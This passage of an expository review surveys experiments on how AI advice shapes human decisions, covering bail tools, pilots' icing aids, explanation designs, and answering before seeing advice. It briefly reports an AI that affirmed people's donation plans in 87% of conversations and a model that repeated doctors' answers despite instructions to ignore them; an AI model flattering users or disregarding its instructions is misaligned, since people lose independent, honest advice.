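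These changes did not improve decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how accurately the judge distinguished defendants who would cause trouble from those who would not. Always following the tool would have been worse, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who didn't need it. Griffin and colleagues report that 28% of defendants in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. Court attendance, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either. The researchers suspect that the scores were poor at ranking risk in Dane County, and that bail altered the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants.

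The judge received the scores and the recommendation on the same printout, so the trial can't show which of them had the effect, and it neither confirms nor contradicts Albright's result. The larger effect in Kentucky could partly be due to the authority of a state law, which the Dane County recommendations lacked. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on such tools and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

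### Answers that replace "I don't know"

An AI's answer can also affect whether a person reaches a conclusion at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

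In four of the experiments, participants who had access to AI chose whether to consult it. In the last, its answer appeared automatically. Some participants in that experiment also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong.

| | No AI | AI answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
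| Declined to answer, money at stake | 39% | 7% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 27% | 7% |
| Correct, money at stake | 27% | 14% |

People with AI were also more confident. In an earlier experiment without payment for accuracy, their confidence averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants can't have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because its advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. Someone who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time should give its answer, even with money at stake. The experiments therefore don't separate the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of mistakenly believing it is accurate. The payments doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the same advice, so some participants had probably been following the AI to save effort rather than because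 they were convinced.

It is unclear whether people would be as quick to stop saying "I don't know" if the AI were usually right, but the consequences would then be less serious. The experiments compared giving people an answer with giving them no help. They did not test an aid that lists evidence on both sides, which might leave more people undecided.

### How people interpret a bare verdict

If people treated a verdict purely as information, their response would depend on how reliable they thought it was. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to look at 160 photographs and estimate the chance that the person in each was over 21. They then showed participants an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and let them revise their estimate. The researchers told only half the participants how accurate the AI was,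 including that it correctly identified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21.

Both groups revised their estimates similarly. This isn't strong evidence that people ignore the AI's reliability, because the two groups ended up with similar beliefs about it. Afterwards, the informed group put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average and the other group put it at 67%. The true figure was 76%.

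The size of the revisions is more informative. At the stated rates, "More likely Over 21" has a likelihood ratio of 0.83 / 0.30, or about 2.8. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to give the revision a rational person would make if they took their own first estimate at face value.

| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Revision by Bayes' rule | Average actual revision |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5% | +4 points | +29 points |
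| About 45% | +24 points | +8 points |

People revised their estimates most when the AI contradicted them most strongly, the reverse of what the rule prescribes. This may be partly sensible, since someone who starts at 2.5% and meets disagreement has reason to suspect that they were overconfident. But people who already agreed with the AI barely moved, and revisions fell to zero at a first estimate of about 62%. In both rows of the table, the average revision covers roughly half the distance to 62%. Participants seem to have treated the verdict as a claim that the chance should be comfortably above 50%, and to have partly accepted it.

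The verdicts raised the share of estimates on the correct side of 50% from 61.8% to 66.2%, but the AI alone was right 76.3% of the time. By the standard of Bayes' rule, the verdicts had too much influence on people who were nearly certain and too little on those who were unsure. Showing a probability might have corrected this, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Advice on choices with no correct answer

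A recommendation can also influence choices that depend on what a person wants. In Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among 11 investments, with a bonus that depended on simulated returns. They then saw either a risky portfolio from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from its GPT-4o, and could revise their own. Both portfolios were based on the same table of returns and risks that the employees had, so the recommendations contained no facts that the employees lacked.

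About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Employees who saw the risky recommendation chose investments with an expected annual return 1.2 percentage points higher, and a standard deviation 2.1 points higher, than employees who saw the cautious one. The two groups' returns relative to risk were not detectably different. The choice of model affected how much risk people took, which is largely a matter of preference, but did not make their portfolios clearly better or worse.

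Half the employees also saw a short rationale for the recommendation. With a rationale, 41% of the difference carried over, compared with 32% without one. The gap was not statistically significant, but the study was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect of the rationale. Every employee received a recommendation, so the study can compare the effects of different recommendations but can't show how people would have decided without one. Anchoring on the displayed percentages could explain some of the movement.

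Discussing a donation with an AI had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without advice.

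| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although the experiment could have missed an effect of several pounds. People who received advice had stated a preference before the conversation, which may have made them less willing to change it. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, so they did not lack respect for it.

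The researchers suggest that the AI had little effect because it adapted to the people it advised. When they put the choice directly to the AI, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The pension recommendations were fixed in advance, which may be one reason they changed people's choices more.

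## Whether people decide better from evidence than from a verdict

A recommendation can change people's decisions without telling them anything new, but this doesn't show that they would decide better without one. To find out, researchers must give some people a verdict and others only the evidence behind it, then compare their decisions both when the verdict is right and when it is wrong. Aviation researchers ran a similar experiment more than 20 years ago.

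### Telling pilots what is wrong or what to do

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can make it stall, and the right response depends on where the ice is. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports a simulator experiment with 27 pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. The status display therefore gave a prediction and the command display gave a recommendation, but neither listed evidence for and against the possible diagnoses.

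Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports how often the pilots stalled, apparently pooling the results for the two displays.

| Information from the aid | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
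| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

At 70% reliability, these rates imply that pilots with an aid stalled about 39% of the time overall (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more often than pilots without one. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time for pilots using it to stall no more often than pilots without one. Pilots could feel signs of the true problem, such as shaking in the airframe or controls. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) attributes the harm mainly to pilots following the aid despite those signs.

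Inaccurate information did more harm when it came as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, add that a command may be better when a pilot must respond to a stall immediately, even if it is sometimes wrong, because the pilot doesn't have to work out what to do from a diagnosis. A status display suits cases where there is more time or where a wrong action would be very dangerous.

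### When the diagnosis itself is wrong

A later meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested for the same trade-off across many kinds of automation. It ranked systems by how much of the work they did, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation generally meant better performance while the system worked and worse performance after it failed. The trade-off was strongest in the six experiments that compared systems for analysing a situation with systems that also helped choose an action. In those six, the rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure, compared with +0.51 and −0.34 across all the experiments.

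These failures were mostly complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task themselves. The −0.90 therefore reflects how well people cope when an aid disappears more than how they respond to bad advice. The analysis also counted only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was.

Manzey and colleagues ran one of the six experiments, and their results complicate the conclusion. They trained 56 engineering students to repair faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One aid gave only a diagnosis of each fault. A second also recommended actions, and a third carried them out once the student approved. The aids gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

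| Help with the fault | Students who sent the wrong repair order |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and actions carried out on approval | 5 of 14 |

All three aids misled many students, and the differences between the aids were not significant. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of the recommendation, but the diagnosis alone clearly had a strong influence. A hospital's aid could mislead doctors in the same way if it stopped recommending biopsies but still displayed a mistaken 80% chance of cancer.

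The students could also check the system's readings. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to spot the mistake. They spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the mistake, so they seem to have looked at the evidence without taking it in.

When the researchers took the aids away at the end of the experiment, students who had received a diagnosis, with or without recommended actions, controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start. Only those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse. In this experiment, people became less able to take over when the aid acted for them, but not when it recommended actions.

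Researchers also disagree about whether the trade-off occurs outside simplified laboratory tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports no trade-off among expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested the trade-off, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall further.

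### Explanations without an answer

None of these aids left people to reach a conclusion from the evidence alone. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested a design that did and measured whether people learned from it. Their idea came partly from navigation research. In one study, people who saw their position on a map found their way equally well with or without arrows showing where to turn, but those without arrows learned more about the area.

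Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are high in fat. Every fact came up in three questions, mixed in with questions about other facts. The first question on a fact tested what the person already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what the person had learned.

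Each person received three kinds of help, each for different facts. With minimal feedback, they answered and then learned only whether they were right. With explanation feedback, they also saw a sentence stating the relevant fact. The third kind came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, which worked differently in each experiment. In the first, the AI recommended a meal and gave the fact before the person answered. In the second, the person answered, then saw the recommendation and the fact and could change the answer. In the third, the AI gave only the fact.

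The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised change = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

A person who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5. For people who got worse, the formula divides the drop by their first score instead. The table compares the first question with the second to show how much the help improved decisions, and with the third to show how much people learned.

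| AI design | Decisions: AI | Decisions: minimal feedback | Learning: AI | Learning: minimal feedback | Learning: explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer, then both (268 people) | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

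All three designs improved decisions, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than minimal feedback. People learned roughly as much from it as from explanation feedback, which the researchers had included as a proven way to teach these facts. A replication with at least 270 new participants supported the same conclusions.

Gajos and Mamykina believe mental effort explains the difference. Someone who sees "choose the meal on the left" can follow that advice without reading further, but someone told only that avocados are high in fat must find the avocado and draw the conclusion, and is more likely to remember the fact as a result.

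The second experiment's result is harder to explain. People had already tried to answer, and then saw the same fact that people learned a lot from when it came as explanation feedback. The main difference was that feedback showed them whether they were right, while the AI's suggestion might have been wrong. The researchers suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback on their answer than to optional information, or may trust facts from human experts more. They may also have accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion without thinking about the reason for it. If so, a human-first design might teach more if people later learned the right answer.

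### What the food experiments leave open

The AI in these experiments was always right, although participants were told only that it was right most of the time. This makes it more striking that people in the first two experiments learned nothing measurable, even from perfect explanations. But because the AI made no mistakes, the third experiment can't show whether people would notice a misleading explanation, or whether leaving out the recommendation reduces overreliance.

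No single experiment compared the three AI designs with one another. Participants were mostly unpaid volunteers in the first experiment and mostly paid online workers in the third, so the figures of 0.341 and 0.422 do not show that explanations alone led to better decisions than recommendations. It is fairer to compare each design with minimal feedback in the same experiment. For decisions, the advantage over minimal feedback was 0.174 with a recommendation and explanation, 0.281 when people answered first and 0.264 with the explanation alone. For learning, the advantages were 0.017, −0.036 and 0.204, in the same order. The replication used only volunteers, so the type of participant probably doesn't explain why people learned in the third experiment.

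The screen layout may have contributed, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer in the other two designs. The explanations were also unusually easy to use. When one meal contains avocado and the question is about fat, being told that avocados are fatty almost gives the answer. A doctor deciding about a biopsy, by contrast, has to weigh several findings that point in different directions.

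People who enjoy thinking learned more from the explanation alone. The researchers combined the third experiment with its replication and split participants into halves by their answers to a short questionnaire on how much they like mental effort. In the explanation-only condition, the half who liked it more scored 0.388 for learning and the other half 0.255. The two halves did not differ significantly with either kind of feedback. The median participant finished the whole study, including the learning test, in six minutes, so the results don't show whether the gains last. Participants also had no special knowledge of nutrition.

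### Evidence for one option or for all of them

The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues compared showing people an AI's verdict with two ways of showing them only evidence. The AI was often wrong. The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction.

One group also saw the AI's prediction and a chart of the weight of evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same chart without the prediction, so they knew how strongly the facts supported the AI's answer but had to work out what that answer was. A third group could see a chart for each of the three prices, as Miller proposes. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was right on six and wrong on six.

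| Display | Brier score | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with evidence for it | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

The Brier score measures both accuracy and confidence. For each house, it is the squared difference between the probability a person assigned to their answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. People who saw evidence for all three prices scored significantly better than both other groups and took no longer, averaging 18 minutes. Still, every group's average was worse than 0.25, the score a person would get by giving every answer a probability of 50%.

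Removing the prediction did not help by itself. People who saw the evidence for the AI's prediction, but not the prediction itself, agreed with the AI less often when it was wrong but also much less often when it was right. Their Brier score was no better than that of people who saw the prediction, and they rated the aid worse for trust, difficulty and their sense of control. In a second experiment, where 95 people explained their choices in writing, those who saw only the evidence often ignored it and relied on what they knew about houses. Le and colleagues suggest that people learned from explanations alone in the food experiments because it was much easier to see which answer those explanations supported.

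The better results with evidence for all three prices may come from the extra evidence rather than from hiding the prediction. That group saw three charts, while the group with the prediction saw only one. With three charts, people could tell when two prices had similar support, and several wrote that they had used this to judge how uncertain a case was. A fourth group, with the prediction and all three charts, would have shown whether the extra evidence or the missing prediction made the difference. The experiment also had no group without an AI, so we can't tell whether any of the displays was better than having no AI.

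The result also depends on how often the AI is wrong. When the AI was right, people with all the evidence answered correctly about 7 percentage points less often than people who saw the prediction. When it was wrong, they avoided its answer about 21 points more often. Their gain in correct answers in these cases was at most 21 points, because someone who rejects a wrong answer of "medium" may still choose wrongly between "low" and "high". If they always chose correctly after rejecting a wrong answer, the two displays would produce equally many correct answers when the AI was right on 76% of houses. If they chose correctly half the time, the break-even point would be 61%. Above the break-even point, showing the prediction would produce more correct answers, assuming that people responded to a more accurate AI in the same way. This fits Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, where the AI was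 far more accurate than the participants and they did better when they saw its label.

### When people bother to check

These results differ partly because some evidence is much easier to use than other evidence. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of getting the answer right. On this account, people rely on the AI when checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth, so overreliance is not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

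Suppose that an AI is wrong one time in five and that checking always reveals the right answer. Then

average gain from checking = 0.2 × value of a correct answer

If a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents on average, and a person should check only if they would accept less than that for the effort. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would bother. An explanation helps if it makes checking easier. It does little when the task is easy, because people can solve it themselves, or when following the explanation takes as much work as doing the task.

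The researchers tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could find the mistake.

The first study varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people followed wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no detectable difference in either, but in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance and made people's answers more accurate. The researchers had expected it to help in medium-sized mazes too.

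The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". These gave the same information but took far more effort to follow, and people accepted more wrong answers with them. The written directions worked no better than no explanation. A complete and correct explanation can therefore fail to help people reject wrong answers because it takes too much effort to use.

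In the third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject advice when the mistake is obvious. The finding is of limited use to designers, because a system that could mark exactly where its reasoning failed could usually correct the answer instead.

In the fourth study, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. The highlighted path reduced overreliance at these rewards too. In the last study, people could choose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for less. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to find where people had no preference between the two. People gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more work, about 17 more in medium-sized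 mazes than in small ones and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to reinterpret earlier failures. When Bansal and colleagues gave people explanations for law-school admission questions, reading the explanation may have taken about as much effort as answering the question. Cognitive forcing may work by making it take more effort to rely on the AI. Both interpretations are plausible, but the maze studies did not test them.

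### Which evidence people will use

Every version of the maze task showed the AI's answer, so these studies test the effect of adding explanations to a verdict. An evidence-only aid gives people no answer to copy, so they have to use the evidence, guess, or rely on what they already know. The same reasoning about effort suggests that such an aid will work when the evidence is easy to use. In the food experiments, using the evidence took one short step, and people both used it and learned from it. In the house-price experiment, people who had to work out which price the evidence supported often gave up and used their own knowledge. Those who could compare the evidence for all three prices used it much more.

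Easy evidence can also be risky. It led everyone to the wrong price for one house, and they had no simple way to tell that it was misleading.

The mazes avoided this problem because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct. Few real decisions come with explanations this easy to verify. A doctor can quickly confirm that a nodule has the irregular edge an aid has highlighted, but the edge only makes cancer more likely. To check the aid's conclusion, the doctor would have to consider what else could cause such an edge and what other findings the aid left out, and that may take as long as diagnosing the nodule unaided.

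## Whether deciding first reduces anchoring without wasting good advice

When checking an AI's conclusion takes as long as reaching one independently, a designer can have people reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Experiments have found that this can reduce the influence of wrong advice, but can also make people stick to their own answer when the advice is right. Which effect matters more seems to depend mainly on how often the AI is right.

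### Three forcing designs and a fallible AI

In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where people had to find and replace the main source of carbohydrate in a meal, the simulated AI was right on 75% of questions. All its mistakes came from failing to recognise the main carbohydrate source in the photograph. If it missed the rice in a curry, for example, it would suggest replacing an ingredient with little carbohydrate. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could find the mistake.

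Each of the 199 online workers tried two of six designs. One design gave no AI advice. Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these also warned people when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people saw the advice only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
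|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Wrong advice did a lot of damage, and forcing undid a little less than half of it. But the small differences in the last two rows were not significant, so forcing did not measurably raise the total score. The averages suggest that this is because forcing prevented many mistakes when the AI was wrong but seems to have lost a few correct answers when the AI was right, which happened three times as often. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the averages imply that when its advice was right, people found the right ingredient on about 72% of questions with an ordinary design and about 67% with a forcing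 design.

The researchers pooled the three forcing designs and found no significant differences among them. Only one design required people to answer first, and each had about 45 users, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence for interrupting people in some way than for making them decide first.

### Who disliked forcing and who gained from it

Buçinca and colleagues' finding that people disliked the most effective designs is a correlation between ratings and performance. Ordinary and forcing designs received similar average ratings on a five-point scale: 3.8 and 3.6 for wanting to use the system often, and 3.9 and 3.7 for trust. Neither difference was significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex. Someone who catches an AI making mistakes also has good reason to trust it less, so the correlation doesn't prove that a design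 must annoy people to be effective.

The researchers then split participants in half by Need for Cognition, the personality trait of enjoying mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the half that scored higher on this trait. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between people who already do well at such tasks and people who don't.

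The evidence for this gap is weak because both halves improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 percentage points) on the easier choice, finding the right ingredient. Enjoying mental effort also didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes in the ordinary designs. The upper half chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the lower half, who made more mistakes of their own instead.

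Forcing also significantly lowered the upper half's ratings for trust and preference, but barely changed the lower half's. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using stricter forcing for people who enjoy effort less, since they might accept it and gain more from it.

### Radiologists who answered first

Professionals may react differently from online workers, who have no expertise to defend. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists each check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then saw the output and could revise.

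The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and the screen added a red triangle if the score was 60% or more. A finding that scores 59% is almost as likely to be present as one that scores 61%, so any jump in diagnoses at 60% shows the effect of the triangle itself. At that threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately, but by only 11 points among those who had answered first. This is good evidence that deciding first reduces anchoring. Because everyone could see the score as well as the triangle, it also supports the idea that a verdict can influence people beyond the prediction behind it.

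The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice made little use of it. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and revised their answer in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than either group, so the radiologists who answered first probably missed many useful corrections. The researchers separately examined findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answer is most reliable.

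| | AI shown at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Across all findings, their accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. The study was too small to detect a difference of one percentage point. The accuracy figures are high partly because only 7% of possible findings were present, so a radiologist could score 93% by reporting nothing.

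The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to say they would seek a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the group that saw the AI's results immediately. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 9% and 22%. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few who asked often could have produced these differences. Still, a hospital that wants disagreements to lead to a second opinion may need to require one.

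Anchoring was also weaker for urgent findings, where it would have mattered most. When the AI flagged an urgent finding, 67% of diagnoses in the AI-first group agreed with it, compared with 65% in the human-first group. For findings that did not need urgent care, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into urgent findings and paid less attention to the AI's flags. They made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs a separate test.

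Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so deciding first did not take longer. But the radiologists who answered first felt the AI slowed them down, and they found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. The researchers think reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort and feels like an interruption.

Studies of lay people have found similarly small effects on accuracy. Ben Green and Yiling Chen compared the two orders in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Buçinca and colleagues cite it as showing that people decide better when they make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, while Fogliato and colleagues call the gains "marginal". In the rearrest experiment mentioned earlier, which Fogliato also led, the order made no clear difference.

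### Doctors who compared their answers with a language model

The veterinary radiologists saw only scores and flags, which gave them little reason to change their minds. A language model can explain where it disagrees with a doctor and why. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to do this. It gave its own diagnoses and next steps, then produced a table comparing them with the doctor's and criticising both.

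The 70 participants were US doctors, almost all in internal medicine, who had an hour to work on up to six written cases. The AI-first group of 27 gave each case to the model before answering. The human-first group of 43 answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then gave the model the case and their answers and had to revise or confirm those answers. This group's first answers also served as the baseline without AI.

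| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored above the baseline in both orders, and the 3-point difference between the orders was not significant. On the part of the score that matters most for treatment, the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference. Seeing the AI's advice still helped doctors who had answered first. Their score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

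Unlike the radiologists, these doctors often changed their minds after deciding. They may have done so because the model gave reasons, because its table showed disagreements, or because the researchers required them to revise or confirm each answer. The trial can't separate these causes.

It also can't show that seeing the AI first is better in itself, because the human-first group's advice was less independent. The model was given these doctors' answers and tended to anchor on them, repeating them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's own list in 48% of human-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. In a further 10% of human-first cases, the model failed to produce the comparison table. A fairer test would have the model complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

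The trial used the same cases and scoring as the one by Goh and colleagues, in which access to ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve performance. Everett and colleagues credit their structured design for the difference. That is plausible because the procedure made every doctor give the model the full case. But the doctors in the newer trial were also more familiar with such tools. In that trial, 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the older one.

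The model was also better at these cases than the doctors, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice. That favours the AI-first order, because anchoring on good advice usually helps. The trial therefore shows that doctors can decide first and still benefit from good advice, but it provides little evidence on whether deciding first protects them from bad advice.

### Prompts that follow the advice

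Partial explanations and prompts to question the advice both leave the advice visible. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations in two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

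Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the main benefit came from making people fill in the gaps, partial explanations should have reduced it more. The result fits the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations help by making an answer easier to check. A full explanation lets a person check the whole path, while a partial one leaves them to work out the rest. In harder fields, where even a full explanation doesn't reveal the mistake, full explanations might not have this advantage.

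People with a high Need for Cognition benefited more from the explanations in these experiments too. The trait may therefore affect how well people use explanations in general, rather than how they respond to forcing.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their prompts about AI-written plans on 214 participants, who reviewed the AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to look for the plan's assumptions, another had to imagine a change to a key step, a third had to do both, and a control group just clicked a button to continue.

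People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who imagined changes accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The researchers conclude that looking for assumptions works best, but in their own statistical model, which adjusts for differences between tasks and participants, the assumptions prompt is associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. The study therefore doesn't establish that either prompt is better than none.

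The study does show that people can misjudge which prompts help them. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly improve accuracy. A company that chose a design based on user ratings might add questions that take time without catching more errors.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Differences in the AI's accuracy explain some of the variation in these results. The calculation used earlier for Designs A and B gives a break-even accuracy for these experiments. When the AI's accuracy is below that level, requiring people to decide first raises the total score.

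| | Gain when the AI is wrong | Loss when the AI is right | Break-even accuracy | Actual AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, right ingredient | 19 points | About 5 points | About 79% | 75% |
| Food, ingredient and replacement | 6 points | About 5 points | About 56% | 75% |
| X-rays, findings with a reliable answer | 4 points | 2 points | About 67% | 94% (all findings) |

These break-even points are rough because the losses in the food experiment come from rounded averages and none of the differences in overall accuracy was significant. On these figures, if people responded in the same way to a food AI that was 95% accurate, forcing would lower their success at finding the right ingredient by about 4 points.

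Current models are much better than GPT-4 at many tasks, which strengthens the case for showing their advice early in those tasks. But an AI that is accurate on average can still be usually wrong on some types of case, such as the scarred lungs in the earlier example. A hospital that knew of one could ask doctors to decide first only on those cases. Buçinca and colleagues likewise propose using forcing only for the small share of decisions where it is likely to help.

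### Experience and time pressure

Expertise affects both the risk of anchoring and the risk of wasting advice. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, more experienced experts relied less on the AI. In their statistical model, their version of the weight of advice was about 0.18 lower for people with more than 15 years' experience than for people with less than five. Experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied less on the AI. Such people need less protection from wrong advice but are more likely to dismiss good advice.

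Asking experienced people to commit to an answer first may therefore prevent few mistakes and make them less likely to accept good advice, as seems to have happened with the radiologists. Wrong advice misleads novices more easily, but their first answers are also less accurate. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no significant effect of years of experience on doctors' scores, and none of these experiments was designed to test whether the best order differs between novices and experts.

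Time pressure makes the choice harder. Rosbach and colleagues limited the pathologists to 10 seconds per image for half of the images. Under this limit, the average weight they gave the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment equally often with and without the limit, in 19 of 280 readings each. But in those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19 without it.

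The AI also reduced average error slightly more for hurried pathologists, although this difference could be chance. Time pressure seems to increase both the benefit of the AI and the harm it does when it is badly wrong. The pathologists had made their unaided estimates two weeks earlier, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering just before seeing the advice would have protected them from its errors. Ten seconds would also leave little time to form a judgment, read the advice and reconsider.

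Habits may matter more in daily work than in these experiments. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested forcing within single sessions. The radiologists who answered first often spent little time on the AI's output, even in a study of only 40 images. A doctor who has followed the same steps for a year might spend even less, or might start entering a careless first answer to see what the AI recommends.

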